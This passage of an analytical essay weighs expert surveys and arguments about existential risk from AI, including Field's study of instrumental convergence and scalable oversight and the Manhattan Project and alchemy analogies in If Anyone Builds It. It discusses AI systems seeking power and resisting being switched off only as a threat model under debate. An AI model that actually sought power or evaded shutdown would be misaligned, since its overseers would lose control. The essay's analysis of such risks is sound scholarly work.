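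However, the field leans towards LeCun on the limits of current technology. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews, in which 52% said that human-level AI would require a fundamental breakthrough and only 19% thought present methods were enough. The poll also found that 64% considered it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Many researchers evidently doubt today's methods but don't share LeCun's confidence about safety.

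One serious weakness of the AI Impacts survey is that answers depend heavily on wording. The researchers' typical answer was 2042 for when machines could automate every task, but 2098 for every occupation. Anything that can do every task can do every job, so the second date should not be 56 years later. Differences in the definitions explain part of the gap, but many respondents probably had no firm forecast.

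The other weakness is that only about 10% of the researchers invited took part. In the discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), Paul Christiano considered the possibility that worried researchers were three times as likely to respond. If 260 of 1,000 invited researchers put the risk at 10% or more, and 20% of them replied but under 7% of the other 740 did, there would be about 52 worried replies and 50 unworried ones. About half the respondents would then be worried, compared with 26% of everyone invited. Nobody knows whether the bias is that large, or even whether it is in this direction. Staff at the leading companies are probably under-represented too, because those companies now publish less in the journals and conferences that AI Impacts sampled from.

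Even researchers who take extinction seriously may have more pressing worries. In the 2024 survey, 83% considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey also disagreed about how fast AI should progress over the next five years, with 34% preferring faster progress and 34% slower.

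Other surveys find wide agreement by asking about smaller disasters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. But the examples of catastrophe included a financial loss of over $100 billion, which a single severe hurricane can cause. A campaigner who cited the study as evidence of a high risk of extinction would be misusing it.

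### Does knowing more about AI safety bring more worry?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested whether AI experts who dismiss the danger know the arguments for it. He surveyed 111 people, mostly academic researchers. One question was about "instrumental convergence", safety researchers' term for the argument that AI systems with different goals would pursue similar subgoals. Hinton's case depends on this argument, yet 63% of respondents had never heard of the term or had only heard of it.

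The respondents least familiar with AI safety concepts were the least worried. One such concept is "scalable oversight", which means keeping control of systems as they become more capable than people. Only 15% of those who knew the term agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs", compared with 41% of those who didn't. Field suggests that much scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research.

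The link is weak, however. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so differences in one account for only about 5% of the differences in the other. There are also several other ways to explain it:

- **Worry leads to study.** Someone who already fears AI has a reason to read about its dangers, while someone who finds the idea silly does not.
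- **The terms belong to a community.** Safety researchers coined most of them, so knowing them may show whom a person talks to as much as what that person understands.
- **Worried people replied more often.** About 90% of those invited did not take part, and Field acknowledges that people interested in safety may have been more willing to.
- **A few respondents had a large effect.** Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study.

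The last explanation may account for much of the correlation. Field's average scores for safety researchers on all nine statements are exact sevenths, such as 1.57 and 4.29, which suggests that only seven of them answered. These seven rejected the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated far more strongly than everyone else. If they also knew instrumental convergence well and most others barely knew it, they could produce a correlation of about −0.2 with no link among the rest. But they cannot explain everything, because leaving them out would raise the 15% figure on switching AI off to just over 20%, still well below 41%.

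Field also gave participants a short text to read, either one of three warnings about technology or a news article that did not mention existential risk. Their views barely changed. This is some evidence against the idea that sceptics merely need to hear the arguments. However, only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so Field could have detected only a large effect, and reading for a few minutes is very different from studying a subject for years.

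Knowing about AI in general does not seem to make people more worried about it. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public about 71 possible developments. The experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public did. This might be because they understand the technology better, or because people who expect good from AI are more likely to make a career of it.

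Field's explanation, unfamiliarity with the vocabulary, cannot account for LeCun's disagreement with Hinton and Bengio, because LeCun knows the subgoal argument and has publicly rejected it for years. Field's results are more useful as a warning about large polls, in which many respondents may be judging a danger without having studied the main argument that it exists.

### Disagreement as a sign of immaturity

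If Anyone Builds It argues that a split like the one among the three laureates is informative because it would not be normal in a mature technical field. By contrast, it claims, roughly 100 out of 100 scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, would have agreed that global thermonuclear war risked catastrophe. It likens AI to alchemy because companies "grow" systems whose inner workings they do not understand.

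The comparison is uneven because the Manhattan Project scientists supposedly agreed on what would happen in a nuclear war, whereas the laureates disagree partly about whether a dangerous AI will ever exist. Most AI researchers would presumably agree that building a hostile superintelligence would be a catastrophe. If the physicists had estimated the chance of a nuclear war by 1990, their answers might have differed as widely as Hinton's and LeCun's, because experts can disagree about what people will choose to do even when they understand the machine perfectly.

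A better comparison is a question the bomb's designers faced in 1942, when Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe calculated that it would not, because the reaction would lose energy faster than it produced it. Physicists could check that calculation because they shared a theory of the reaction. AI researchers have no theory from which to calculate whether a system will seek power, so they continue to disagree. On this narrower point, the page is right that the science is immature, and the failed predictions about radiologists and language models are further evidence.

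The page argues that immaturity is reassuring in most fields, because physicists who were still debating the nature of matter could not have built a bomb. AI companies can make more capable systems without understanding them, so ignorance does not limit them in the same way. That is a good reason not to be reassured by the lack of consensus. The page concedes that disagreement does not establish the book's thesis that building superintelligence would kill everyone, and it tells readers to judge the arguments for themselves.

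An immature science should also make people less confident in predictions of disaster. Soares and Yudkowsky could answer that some failures are easy to foresee. Nobody needed modern chemistry to predict that an alchemist would not turn lead into gold, because almost everything he might try would fail. If only a few of the possible goals for a superintelligence were safe, engineers working without a theory would probably miss them too. LeCun expects developers to correct their mistakes gradually, and alchemists did learn to make useful acids and alloys that way. The analogy therefore helps Soares and Yudkowsky only if nobody could correct the first serious mistake with a superintelligence.
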